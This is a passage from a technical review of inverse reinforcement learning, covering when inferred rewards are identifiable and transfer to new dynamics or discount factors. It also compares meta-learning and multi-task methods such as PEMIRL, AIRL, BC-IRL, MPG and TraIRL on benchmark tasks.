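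They illustrate this with a grid on which an agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other three directions are slippery in the same way. One reward gives 1 for landing anywhere to the right and −1 for landing anywhere to the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Moving right averages 1 under both rewards, moving left averages −1, and moving up or down averages 0. If the floor stops being slippery, the first reward still favours moving right, but the second favours moving left.

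### Changing how much the future counts

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, even if the dynamics stay the same. Skalse and Abate proved that if a demonstrator model is unaffected by potential shaping under one discount factor, a reward inferred from its demonstrations isn't guaranteed to give the right policy under any other. The only exception is an environment in which actions never affect what happens next.

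In their three-state example, an agent can go directly from s₀ to s₂ or take a detour through s₁. Adding γ₁X to the reward for the step into s₁ and subtracting X from the reward for the step out of it leaves the detour's value unchanged for a demonstrator with discount factor γ₁, because the subtracted X comes one step later and is discounted to γ₁X. For an agent with discount factor γ₂, the detour's value changes by (γ₁ − γ₂)X.

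With γ₁ = 0.9 and X = 200, the additions to the reward are 180 and −200. They cancel for the demonstrator, who discounts the second to −180. An agent with γ₂ = 0.89 discounts it to −178, so the detour gains 180 − 178 = 2. If the direct route is better by 1 under the true reward, this agent takes the detour.

### How both theorems can be true

S′-redistribution and shaping both need rewards that Fu and colleagues exclude by requiring the reward to depend only on the current state. S′-redistribution gives different rewards to two outcomes of the same action, which a state-only reward can't do. Shaping usually makes the reward depend on the action, because the shaping term depends on the state the action leads to. If the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy the decomposability condition, the only shaping that keeps the reward state-only is adding a constant.

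| Rewards the learner considers | What one environment leaves undetermined | Does the reward transfer to new dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of state, action and next state | Shaping and S′-redistribution | No guarantee, however small the change |
| Functions of state and action | Shaping, averaged over next states | Not in general, as the swapped rooms show |
| Functions of state, with deterministic dynamics and all states linked | A constant | Yes |

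The table assumes that the learner knows the policy of a maximum-entropy demonstrator exactly. In the last row, the reward also transfers to other discount factors, because adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal policy under any of them.

Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the set of rewards can remove their negative results, provided the true reward is in the restricted set and the learning method always returns a reward from that set.

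A weaker restriction can also help. Rewards such as 19.9 and −170.1 for two outcomes of the same step may be possible but very unlikely. Suppose the true reward almost certainly belongs to a set of simple or sparse rewards, and the learner prefers rewards from that set. Then a guarantee that holds within the set holds with high probability. The theorems about small changes concern the worst case, so they don't show that a typical inferred reward fails after a typical change.

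### When the true reward depends on actions

People often care about how they do something as well as where they end up. A driver may dislike braking hard, and a person moving furniture may avoid heavy lifting. A state-only reward must either omit such preferences or include them as part of the value of the states where they arise.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-room example likes going left, whichever room that leads to. A learner restricted to state-only rewards has to explain this as a preference for room L. After the swap, it chooses "right" to reach L, while the demonstrator would still choose "left". The learner loses the full reward available, as it would if it mistook a preference for a room for a preference for an action, which is the error the restriction prevents.

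When the environment stays the same, the state-only restriction doesn't always lower the score as much as it did on Half-Cheetah. In Fu and colleagues' other imitation tests, the state-only version of AIRL scored 1,089.3 on the ant, compared with 1,238.6 for the unrestricted version, and 136.4 on a simulated swimmer, compared with 139.1.

With enough data, a learner can sometimes detect that the reward doesn't depend on state alone, because no state-only reward fits the policy. A single demonstration isn't enough for this check, because it shows at most one action in most of the states it visits.

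Adding the last action to the description of the state doesn't solve the problem either. In the two rooms, the states would become "in L after going left" and "in R after going right". After the swap, the agent can be in R after going left, a state no demonstrator visited. The learner again has to guess whether the room or the action mattered.

### Demonstrations from two environments

Instead of restricting the reward, a learner can observe the same preferences at work in two environments. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies of maximum-entropy demonstrators with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Each policy gives a formula for the reward, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

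log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)]

The only unknowns are the value functions v₁ and v₂. With |S| states and |A| actions, the learner has |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes either policy, so the equations can determine the reward at best up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues proved that if nothing else remains free, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant, but they gave no practical way to check this condition. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation. They wrote the coefficients of the unknowns as a matrix with one row for each state-action pair. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, that is, 2|S| −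 1 linearly independent rows.

We can check a version of the two-room example by hand. The agent chooses "left" or "right" at every step, forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the first environment, "left" leads to L and "right" leads to R, from either room. The second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. The coefficients are as follows, with the signs of the last two columns reversed, which doesn't affect the rank.

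| State and action | v₁(L) | v₁(R) | v₂(L) | v₂(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In L, "left" | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| In L, "right" | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| In R, "left" | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| In R, "right" | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

With two states, the rank must be 3 to identify the reward up to a constant, and it is. A change to the reward that affects neither demonstrator must be shaping in both environments. Let d₁ be the potential of R minus that of L in the first environment, and d₂ the same difference in the second. Each action leads to the same room wherever the agent starts, so comparing one action across the two rooms gives d₁ = d₂. Comparing the two actions within one room gives d₁ = −d₂, because the second environment swaps where they lead. Both differences must therefore be zero, so the change can only be a constant. If the two environments were identical, the rank would be 2 and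 the ambiguity would remain.

Demonstrations under two discount factors can also identify the reward, without any change to the dynamics. Rolland and colleagues show that this works under the same condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from one demonstrator. The looping rooms meet this condition. The mismatch that keeps an inferred reward from transferring to a new discount factor also makes demonstrations under a second discount factor informative.

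Demonstrations in any number of environments can't determine the reward if part of the state evolves on its own, such as the weather or the stock market. A demonstrator who can't influence the weather behaves the same whether or not the reward includes a bonus for sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments. The ambiguity is harmless if the agent can't influence the weather in the new environment either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two demonstrators produces an optimal policy in a third environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

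They also combine the two remedies. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, the learner needs to find only the weights, and a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. Whether it can be identified then depends on whether any combination of the features could act as shaping in both environments.

### From exact policies to recorded demonstrations

The rank condition is either met or not, and it assumes that both policies are known exactly. With real data, barely meeting the condition may be of little use. Cao and colleagues warned that errors in the estimated policies can dominate the result if the equations are nearly redundant, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how severe this problem can be.

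Their example has two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with no reward. In the first environment, the demonstrator's actions don't affect where it goes, so it chooses at random. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect, of size β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but the exact opposite of the true reward still explains the first demonstrator perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions matter, a policy trained on the opposite reward loses about 4.8, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step totals 10.

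With β = 0.01, the second demonstrator takes the slightly worse action about 49.8% of the time, and would take it about 50.2% of the time under the opposite reward. The learner would need to observe roughly 50,000 choices in that state before the difference was twice the standard error.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use an angle instead of the rank. In the space of possible rewards, the shaping terms that one environment hides form a flat subspace through the origin. *Principal angles* measure how much the subspaces of two environments differ in direction. The first angle is always zero because every environment hides a constant added to the reward. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and the larger it is, the more informative the data are.

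For the looping rooms and their swapped version, the second angle is about 84°, close to the maximum of 90°. If the second environment isn't swapped but each action leads to the wrong room 1% of the time, the rank condition still holds, but the angle falls to about 0.6°.

Their main theorem turns the angle into a bound on suboptimality. Suppose both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward. A policy trained on that reward is then within ε of optimal in any environment with the same states and actions, where

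ε = ε̂ / ( C × sin²(θ₂ / 2) )

Here θ₂ is the second principal angle and C depends on the rest of the problem. The quantity 1 / sin²(θ₂ / 2) is about 18,000 times as large for the 1% slip as for the swapped rooms, so the learner would have to fit the demonstrators that much more closely for the same guarantee.

The number of demonstrations that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show to be sufficient grows with 1/ε̂², and C can be tiny. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, this bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, that factor alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million. They acknowledge that the constants are large and stress that these values describe the worst case. The bound also gets worse as the demonstrator becomes more consistent, because a demonstrator who almost never picks the worse action reveals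 little about how much worse it is.

Their experiments are more encouraging, though they used far more than one demonstration: each of two demonstrators gave between 1,000 and a million. The demonstrators moved through a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra step, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. They then tested the inferred reward with a south wind, and with no wind but the actions reassigned. The reward transferred better to both tests when stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

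### What one demonstrator can guarantee

With only one demonstrator, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee good performance only for small changes of dynamics. The bound contains the term

D² sin²(θ_max)

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards the learner considers, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. This term doesn't shrink with more data. In the looping rooms, with rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 0.0004 for a 1% slip and about 4 for a swap. A large angle is therefore good between two training environments but bad between training and use. Villin and colleagues make a related point when they say that a reward from one environment transfers only where the parts of the reward that the two environments reveal overlap enough.

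This guarantee for small changes is compatible with the result of Skalse and Abate, who rule one out under different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and require them to depend only on the state and action. The misleading rewards of 19.9 and −170.1 violate both restrictions. The two papers also measure failure differently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the reward lost, while Skalse and Abate compare how rewards rank policies. If the best and worst policies differ by only 0.01 in reward, a learner can rank them in exactly the wrong order and still lose only 0.01.

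The guarantee also assumes that the demonstrator visits every state with some minimum frequency and that the inferred reward explains the demonstrator's whole policy well. One short demonstration is far from enough to establish either assumption.

### A prior learned in a single environment

Together, these theorems imply a limit on what meta-training can achieve, though none of them addresses it directly. When the tasks of a family share the same dynamics, even unlimited demonstrations of each earlier task determine its reward only up to shaping, and the shaping could differ from task to task. A prior learned from these demonstrations can capture which behaviours are common in the family, but not which of the rewards consistent with a behaviour is the common one, unless the form of the reward leaves only one candidate. The new demonstration can't distinguish between these rewards either,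 because it comes from the same dynamics.

The theorems discussed so far mostly assume a finite number of states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed dynamics and starting conditions, the same shaping ambiguity exists in much more general state and action spaces, so it also applies to robot arms, which move continuously.

PEMIRL's reward r(s, m) depends on the state and the context but not on the action. Yu and colleagues built this restriction into the network, so PEMIRL didn't learn it from the 100 earlier tasks. Its success in the changed maze is consistent with Fu and colleagues' theorem, applied separately to each context. Gleave and Habryka's gridworld method also excluded actions from the reward, by assuming one score per cell. If either method had used a reward that depended on both state and action, more tasks from the same environment wouldn't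 have removed the ambiguity in the reward.

A general preference for simple rewards may not remove this ambiguity. In the two-room example, where going left leads to room L, "likes being in L" and "likes going left" are equally simple. Suppose half of the earlier demonstrators favour L and half favour R. A learner that assumes people care about rooms and one that assumes they care about actions then predict the same demonstrations, however many tasks they see. If a new person goes left and somebody then swaps the rooms, the two learners choose opposite actions.

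Even recording some of the earlier tasks after the swap might not help. If each person appears in only one recording and preferences are evenly split, about half of the recordings go left before and after the swap, whether people care about rooms or actions. The learner needs either recordings of the same person in both environments or a population with uneven preferences. For example, suppose 90% of people favour L, or going left, and everyone follows their preference 73% of the time. About 68% of recordings then go left before the swap. Afterwards, 32% go left if people care about rooms, and 68% if they care about actions.

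## Do the single-demonstration results hold up on harder tasks?

Identifiability theorems describe which rewards fit the data, but a learning algorithm still has to find one. In 2018, a year before PEMIRL, Gleave and Habryka reported that adversarial IRL couldn't do this reliably on a simple driving task, even with 100 demonstrations.

### A car between two hills

In their version of a standard test called mountain car, a car starts in a valley between two hills with a flag on each. Touching the goal flag earns 100 points, touching the decoy loses 100, and touching either flag ends the episode. Using the engine carries a small penalty. In the fixed version of the task, the goal is always on the same side. In the variable version, the goal always has the same colour, say blue, but its side is random in each episode. The state includes the positions of both flags.

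Gleave and Habryka combined AIRL with a meta-learning algorithm called Reptile, which looks for a good starting point for the reward network. The learner picks a task, runs N steps of AIRL from its current starting weights φ to reach new weights θ_N, then moves the starting point part of the way there:

φ ← φ + α(θ_N − φ)

Unlike MandRIL, this doesn't require differentiating through the learning steps, which makes it cheaper.

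In the fixed version, both ordinary and meta-learned AIRL found near-optimal policies from a few demonstrations. In the variable version, ordinary AIRL couldn't reliably find a good policy even from 100 demonstrations. Meta-learned AIRL also failed, even though the test task was one of the two it had trained on. Reptile can find a useful starting point only if AIRL makes steady progress on each task.

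Too little data can't explain the failure, because in 100 episodes with random sides, the blue flag almost certainly appears on both.

Gleave and Habryka suspect that the trouble arises because the best route goes left in some episodes and right in others, and AIRL's policy may settle on one direction. They compare this to *mode collapse* in generative adversarial networks, where the generator imitates only some of the kinds of example in its training data. A car that always drove left would reach the goal and the decoy equally often, and average about zero points.

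They also found that the reward often overfitted to the policy AIRL trained alongside it. Retraining on the reward failed from most random starting policies, even when AIRL's own policy did well. The discriminator only has to separate the demonstrator's actions from those of the current policy, so it gets little correction in states that this policy avoids. A new policy visits those states early in training, and the reward there may be wrong or flat.

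PEMIRL's success in the changed maze depends on this kind of retraining. Yu and colleagues may have reduced the overfitting by also training on samples from earlier rounds. Each of their maze tasks had a single target, so the policy never had to switch between opposite behaviours within a task.

When AIRL worked on the mountain car, it needed so few demonstrations that meta-learning had little room to improve on it. Gleave and Habryka argue that the problem doesn't show up in most simulated robot benchmarks because one form of behaviour solves them, while practical tasks such as multi-step assembly need several. Their evidence is preliminary and comes from one environment.

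### Rewards that are high only along the demonstrations

A reward can also fail when the dynamics and goal stay the same but the agent starts somewhere new. Szot, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *BC-IRL* (2023) with a point that has to move to the centre of a square. The learner received four five-step demonstrations, each approaching from a different direction. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the four paths, which formed an X, and uniformly low elsewhere. An agent that starts between the arms of the X therefore gets no signal about which direction to move.

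Maximum-entropy methods raise the reward of demonstrated trajectories relative to the others available to the agent. A reward can do this without increasing towards the goal in places the demonstrator never went. The theorems about state-only rewards don't apply here because four short paths don't reveal the demonstrator's whole policy.

BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces. The learner improves its policy by one step of reinforcement learning on the current reward, then compares the new policy's actions with the demonstrator's. It adjusts the reward so that the same policy update would have brought the actions closer. With reward weights ψ, policy weights θ and step size α, the learner looks for

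min over ψ of E[ (π_θ′(s) − a)² ], where θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ, ψ)

Here J is the policy's expected return under the current reward, the gradient is with respect to θ, and the average is over demonstrated states and actions. The policy explores as it learns, so the reward has to give it useful guidance in every state it visits. MandRIL also evaluates a reward after a learning step, but that step changes the reward's weights. MandRIL also learns from many tasks, while BC-IRL uses demonstrations of only one.

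On the point task, BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a bowl around the centre. Szot and colleagues then retrained policies from starting positions that didn't overlap with the demonstrated ones. The average squared distance to the goal at the end of an episode was 0.04 for BC-IRL and 0.53 for AIRL. AIRL's standard error was 0.78 over only three runs, so that comparison is uncertain. Two other maximum-entropy methods averaged 1.04 and 1.60, with much smaller standard errors.

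With three times as much training, a policy retrained on AIRL's reward reached 0.08. So the reward peaked in nearly the right place, and retraining had failed because the peak was hard to find. Suboptimality doesn't capture this difficulty, because it ignores how long a learner takes to find the best policy. Szot and colleagues transferred the state-only part of AIRL's reward without the shaping terms, which might have sped up learning.

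The difference was clearer on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a point in space. The learner received 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube 20 cm wide. The test goals came from larger cubes, and the learner got no new demonstrations.

| Width of the test cube | Retraining on BC-IRL's reward | Retraining on AIRL's reward | AIRL's policy, without retraining | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
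| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% | 35% |

AIRL's reward was much more useful than a copied policy in the 40 cm test cube, but no better in the 55 cm one, where the original cube fills only about 5% of the volume. Both methods had succeeded in at least 96% of episodes on the original goals, so good performance there did not predict how well they would do in the larger cubes.

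Another test used a single demonstration and no earlier tasks. A simulated three-fingered robot had to bring each fingertip to a target from new starting joint positions. The error after retraining was about 0.006 for BC-IRL and 0.012 for AIRL. However, the new starting positions were all close to the demonstrated one, and Szot and colleagues didn't change the dynamics in either robot experiment.

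### A benchmark with nine tasks

Liu and Zhang made the most recent direct comparison of PEMIRL with other methods on robot tasks. Their nine tasks are reaching a coloured ball in a maze, stacking a purple block on a blue one, and seven that involve objects such as drawers, doors and levers. Conditions vary within each task. In the seven object tasks, for example, the object, the table and the robot's arm can start in different positions, and irrelevant objects are present.

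Their method, MPG (Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL), adds two terms to get the reward for a step from s to s′:

R = d(τ, s, a) + λ( p(s) − p(s′) )

The discriminator d is a network that classifies whether a step (action a in state s) belongs to the same task as a demonstration τ. Each positive example pairs a demonstration with a step from the same task, while each negative example pairs a demonstration with a step from another task or one that the learner's own policy took. Training on these pairs enables d to recognise a task from a demonstration even when the objects have moved.

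The second term is the bonus for moving closer to the demonstrated states, with p as the estimated distance. Measuring this distance directly would mean finding the shortest route back from every state. MPG instead pushes p as high as possible in the states its policy visits, subject to two constraints. In demonstrated states p must be zero, and for every observed step it must satisfy

p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ

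where ζ is the cost of one step. If one observed route leads back to a demonstrated state in three steps and another in five, the shorter route limits p to 3ζ. Liu and Zhang compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain sets the distance. With their settings, ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, each step closer adds 0.1 to the reward, while d adds between 0 and 1.

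The two parts also help each other. When d's confidence that a step is expert behaviour reaches 80% or 90%, depending on the task, MPG adds the state at that step to the demonstrated states. This gives the robot more states to return to than the few recordings alone provide.

The table shows average success over all nine tasks and on three of them. The cloning method takes a demonstration as input and copies behaviour from related tasks as well as the new one.

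| Method | All nine tasks | Opening a drawer | Stacking blocks | Locking a door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPG | 81.2% | 94.1% | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| Demonstration-conditioned cloning | 40.7% | 57.2% | 0.4% | 52.0% |
| GAIL | 35.9% | 17.7% | 25.9% | 22.0% |
| Multitask AIRL | 26.1% | 25.3% | 9.1% | 33.0% |
| PEMIRL | 11.0% | 34.2% | 0.7% | 15.4% |

MPG had the highest average on eight tasks. In the maze, a method that rewards progress along the demonstrated path scored 96.0%, and MPG scored 94.1%. On door locking, MPG's lead over cloning is small compared with the 95% confidence intervals, which are ±32 and ±17 percentage points over five runs.

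Cloning had the highest average of the nine baselines, including those that learn a reward. Liu and Zhang take this as a sign that inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly when there are few demonstrations and a lot of variation.

All of these tests used more than one demonstration of the new task. The learner received 2 each for the maze and for opening a door, 25 each for block stacking and for pulling a lever, and 5 or 10 for each of the other tasks. The average over all nine was about 10. The learner also had 200 demonstrations of each related task, with three related tasks for the maze and for block stacking, and ten for each of the others. Liu and Zhang used a single demonstration only in an illustration, which maps the learned reward in an empty grid.

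MPG's score also doesn't show that its reward is robust. The reward changes along with the policy throughout training, and Liu and Zhang say it "cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch". The 81.2% measures how well a policy performs after practising in the new task's environment. The DVD baseline used a fixed reward from a similar discriminator, trained beforehand on demonstrations alone. It succeeded only 14.6% of the time, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the policy exploiting the reward's errors.

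### Why PEMIRL scored 11%

Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's low score to having to meta-train within a fixed budget. Unlike MPG, PEMIRL also has to train in the environments of all the related tasks. MPG's training curves cover 6 to 12 million steps per task. If PEMIRL had 7 million steps to divide evenly among eleven environments, it would get fewer than 700,000 in each. Yu and colleagues used more than four times the full 7 million for the point maze, a much easier problem than handling drawers and doors.

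The setup put PEMIRL at other disadvantages. The other methods generally started from a policy that already copied the demonstrations. Liu and Zhang didn't do this for PEMIRL because its policy also takes a context as input. Such a policy can still learn by copying, as in Yu and colleagues' Meta-IL baseline, but the context network has to learn at the same time. The seven object tasks also had different dynamics, whereas PEMIRL assumes that tasks differ only in reward.

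The comparison didn't test PEMIRL's central claim either. Liu and Zhang included the new task in PEMIRL's training data, so PEMIRL didn't have to infer the reward of an unseen task. They also don't describe retraining on its inferred reward in a changed environment. They ran all the baselines themselves, so better tuning might raise some of the scores. The result is good evidence that PEMIRL is an inefficient way to learn one new task, but we can't conclude much from it about whether PEMIRL's rewards transfer.

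### More demonstrations and more related tasks

More demonstrations of the new task often helped. On door locking, MPG's success rate rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 5 to 25. MPG needed fewer to press a button behind a wall, reaching 80% success with five. On block stacking and plate sliding, success levelled off at about 60%. Liu and Zhang suspect that further progress on these two tasks would require a more sophisticated reward function or a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

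With 200 demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks, while behavioural cloning, GAIL and SQIL averaged 70%. SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 for everything else, had an easier version of the tasks with less variation. The baselines therefore scored low in the main comparison partly because they had so few demonstrations.

Having more related tasks did not always improve performance. On block stacking, the learner did better with demonstrations of four related tasks than with two, but eight were no better than four. On lever pulling, going from 5 to 18 made almost no difference. The related tasks were still useful, because without them MPG did about as well in most environments as it did with the distance term alone. Liu and Zhang conclude that once the learner has a moderate variety of tasks, more of them add little new information.

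### Other tests of PEMIRL

PEMIRL had already done poorly on tasks with several stages in 2023, when *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used it as a baseline for a new method, MH-AIRL. The other baseline was SMILe, a similar method with a context for each task. In one task, a simulated runner has to reach half its target speed, stop, and then reach the full speed. In another, a kitchen robot has to complete four jobs in a given order, with objects such as a kettle and a microwave. MH-AIRL beat both older methods on all four tasks tested, with the widest gaps in the kitchen and on a task where a simulated ant had to pass through intermediate goals.

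Memory may explain part of that gap. At a quarter of its target speed, the runner should speed up in the first stage and slow down in the second. A policy that depends only on the current state and the task can't do both. MH-AIRL's policy also depends on which skill it used last, which can indicate the stage. All the context-based methods received the code for each test task directly, so this comparison didn't measure inference from a demonstration.

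*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* reports results more favourable to contexts. On three simulated problems, such as people deciding whether to go out during an epidemic, its method learned policies much closer to the demonstrators' than two methods without a context did. But the tasks were designed to have different rewards, which a method without a context can't represent, and PEMIRL wasn't one of the baselines.

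*Does Latent Context Help?* reports a different result on real recordings of 3,186 Arctic voyages by 202 ships. The researchers treated each ship as a separate task and inferred its context from three voyages. On ships outside the training data, a neural-network reward without a context gave the ships' actual moves 50.9% higher probability than a linear reward did. Adding PEMIRL's context lowered that probability by 16.5%. Most of the differences between ships came from their routes and conditions such as sea ice, which the reward already took into account.

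The researchers also froze the inferred rewards and trained new policies on them. These policies reached their destinations 59.1% of the time without a context and 59.2% with one, compared with 8.9% for random movement. Retraining worked far better than reusing the policy trained alongside PEMIRL's reward, which succeeded only 4.2% of the time. Gleave and Habryka had found the opposite on the mountain car, where reusing the policy worked better than retraining. The highest success rate after retraining, 80.9%, came from using the state-only part of the reward from a version of AIRL with separate shaping terms.

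That version of PEMIRL was adapted from the code released with MH-AIRL. Liu and Zhang also used that code, so the two sets of poor results are not fully independent. The Arctic researchers therefore ran Yu and colleagues' original code. It predicted the ships' moves better than any other reward-inferring method they tested, probably because it also trains its policy to copy demonstrated actions. But policies retrained on its reward succeeded only 35% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over three runs. In one run, the retrained policy did about as well as random movement. The rewards had grown to around a thousand in size, which may have made them hard to learn from. Adding shaping terms back raised the average success rate to 43%.

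A context can't help much if the ships have no hidden preferences, so the researchers also simulated two groups of ships that favoured different compass directions. A model given each ship's group would have assigned the ship's moves about 14% higher probability than a model shared by all ships. PEMIRL's context didn't separate the groups, and a classifier that guessed a ship's group from its context was right only half the time. This test used one run and ten test ships. Raising the weight of the mutual-information term from 0.01 to 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues used, closed about half of PEMIRL's gap to AIRL.

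## What other kinds of shared structure let rewards carry over?

PEMIRL has to fit everything specific to a new task into one context variable, and in the test with simulated ships that variable did not capture the ships' preferences. Other researchers have made more specific assumptions about what tasks have in common. The tasks might combine the same few reward components, or share a goal that involves only part of the state. Such an assumption leaves the learner less to infer about a new task, but it also excludes new tasks that don't fit it.

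### Reward components that tasks combine

Breaking a wine glass is bad whether a robot is loading the dishwasher or setting the table. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on overlaps of this kind. They assume that each task's reward combines a few components from a common stock. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights for task t are

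θₜ = L sₜ

Each column of the matrix L is a component, which is a full set of feature weights. The vector sₜ holds the task's coefficients, one for each component, and a penalty on their size keeps most of them at zero.

The learner receives the tasks one at a time, with no information about how many remain. It handles each one in four steps.

1. Run ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on the task's demonstrations to get a first estimate of the weights, αₜ.
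2. Work out how quickly the fit to the demonstrations gets worse as the weights move away from αₜ in each direction.
3. Choose coefficients that keep L sₜ close to αₜ, especially in the directions where the fit gets worse quickly.
4. Adjust the components in L to suit the new task as well as the earlier ones.

Where the demonstrations contain little information, the components determine the reward. Suppose one component assigns reward to all 25 cells around a green object. If the demonstrations show a preference for three of those cells, that component's coefficient rises, which raises the inferred reward for the other 22 cells too.

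Mendez and colleagues tested this on Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid where each coloured object adds a reward or penalty to the 5 × 5 area around it. Each of the 100 tasks assigned its own values to between two and four colours. A second test used 100 simulated drivers who preferred different lanes and speeds. The researchers trained policies on the inferred rewards in new random layouts. After enough tasks, the method beat ordinary maximum-entropy IRL in both reward accuracy and policy return. When it also updated the coefficients of earlier tasks to suit the latest components, it beat a strong single-task method. The single-task method took 1,008 seconds per Objectworld task, while theirs took 17. Many of the learned components matched the area around one colour, but some mixed two or three colours.

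However, the learner received 32 demonstrations of each Objectworld task and 256 of each driver. With only one demonstration, the first step can fail. In the two-room example, a single demonstration of going left gives no finite estimate of how much better L is than R, so there is no αₜ for the coefficients to stay close to. Fitting the coefficients directly to the demonstration would avoid this, because the penalty keeps them finite. For example, if the difference between the rooms is the only component and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best estimate of that difference is about 2.2. Mendez and colleagues start from an objective that fits the coefficients directly, but replace it with an approximation around αₜ so that the learner doesn't have to revisit old demonstrations.

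The method can't represent a preference that no combination of components covers. If every earlier driver cared only about lanes and speeds, the learner would have to attribute a new driver's long distance from other cars to unusual preferences about lanes and speeds. A single demonstration would hardly change the components, though many could reshape them.

### An abstract state that leaves out the legs

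Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, assume that the tasks share a goal and try to learn which parts of the state matter for it. Their example is the simulated ant with two disabled legs. The joints move very differently depending on which legs work, but the torso moves similarly. A reward for the torso's movement should therefore work whichever two legs are disabled.

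Their method, TraIRL, has to learn to pick out the torso. An encoder network compresses each state into a shorter code, the *abstract state*. All the environments share this encoder, but each has its own decoder, which reconstructs the full state from the code. Since the decoders can supply the details of each body, the encoder can leave them out. A discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's abstract states from those of the learner's policy, and a small separate network learns a reward that is high for abstract states the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

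In one test, TraIRL received 50 demonstrations from a simulated Half-Cheetah with a disabled rear leg and 50 from one with a disabled front leg. Gui and Doshi then froze the learned reward and used it to train a new policy on an unimpaired cheetah, with no new demonstrations. The new policy scored 5,835, or 91% of the expert's 6,420. The best alternative, an imitation method designed for changes in dynamics (I2L), scored 4,513. On ants with new pairs of disabled legs, TraIRL reached 87% and 88% of the expert's score, while I2L reached 77% and 73%.

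Both training environments were necessary. When Gui and Doshi learned a reward from only the cheetah with the disabled rear leg, it scored 533 on the cheetah with the disabled front leg, where an expert scores 5,499. The reward depended only on the state, but the state includes every joint, so the reward could favour the joint positions of one gait. Gui and Doshi also found that the part of the ant's state that most affected the abstract state was the torso's forward speed, which is close to the true goal of running forwards.

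TraIRL's lead over I2L depends on its settings, though. When Gui and Doshi halved the weight on the encoder's regularisation, the score on the unimpaired cheetah fell to 4,541, about the same as I2L's. Reducing a penalty on the discriminator from 10 to 1 raised the scores in both training environments but cut the score on the unimpaired cheetah to 3,228, so choosing the penalty by training scores would have picked the worse setting. The paper also reports inconsistent scores for the chosen regularisation setting, 4,746 in the discussion of the regularisation test and 5,835 in the tables.

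Gui and Doshi prove that the reward transfers if an expert in the new environment would produce nearly the same distribution of abstract states as the experts in the old ones. "Transfers" here means that the distributions match to within a small distance, not that the policy loses little true reward. The learner can't check the condition in advance, because that requires demonstrations from the new environment.

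Gui and Doshi tested a case where the condition fails. Leg 0 was disabled on both training ants and was the only working leg on the test ant. The retrained policy scored 152, against 1,655 for the expert. When the learner used one demonstration from the test ant to train a new encoder, with the reward kept fixed, the score rose to 1,397. The demonstration served a different purpose than in PEMIRL. The learner already had a reward that captured the goal, and it used the demonstration to map the unfamiliar body's states to the abstract states it had already learned.

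The same procedure also transferred a reward from ants to the Half-Cheetah, whose state has 17 numbers instead of 27. With one cheetah demonstration, the procedure reached 84% of the expert's score. TraIRL reached 75% without a demonstration, but a person first had to specify that good behaviour meant high forward speed, which is nearly the whole reward.

A new goal is harder for TraIRL. Gui and Doshi learned a reward from a robot arm that feeds a person, then used that reward to train the arm to scratch an itch. The policy scored −20.1, slightly worse than I2L's −19.6. With a fixed bonus added for reaching the itch, it scored −3.8, close to the expert's −1.2. They call the bonus reward shaping, but it adds the new goal to the reward, whereas potential shaping would have left the best policy unchanged.

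### Separate codes for the environment and the goal

ConTraIRL requires the new task to combine a goal and dynamics that appeared separately in earlier demonstrations, a condition that Gui and colleagues call *source support*. For example, in one new task, a simulated swimmer that can move only its first joint has to swim forwards. The earlier demonstrations include a swimmer with the same working joint swimming backwards and one with a different working joint swimming forwards.

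Two encoders turn each state s into two codes, Φ_d(s) for the dynamics and Φ_g(s) for the goal. The reward is the sum of two similarities:

r(s) = Φ_d(s) · z_d + Φ_g(s) · z_g

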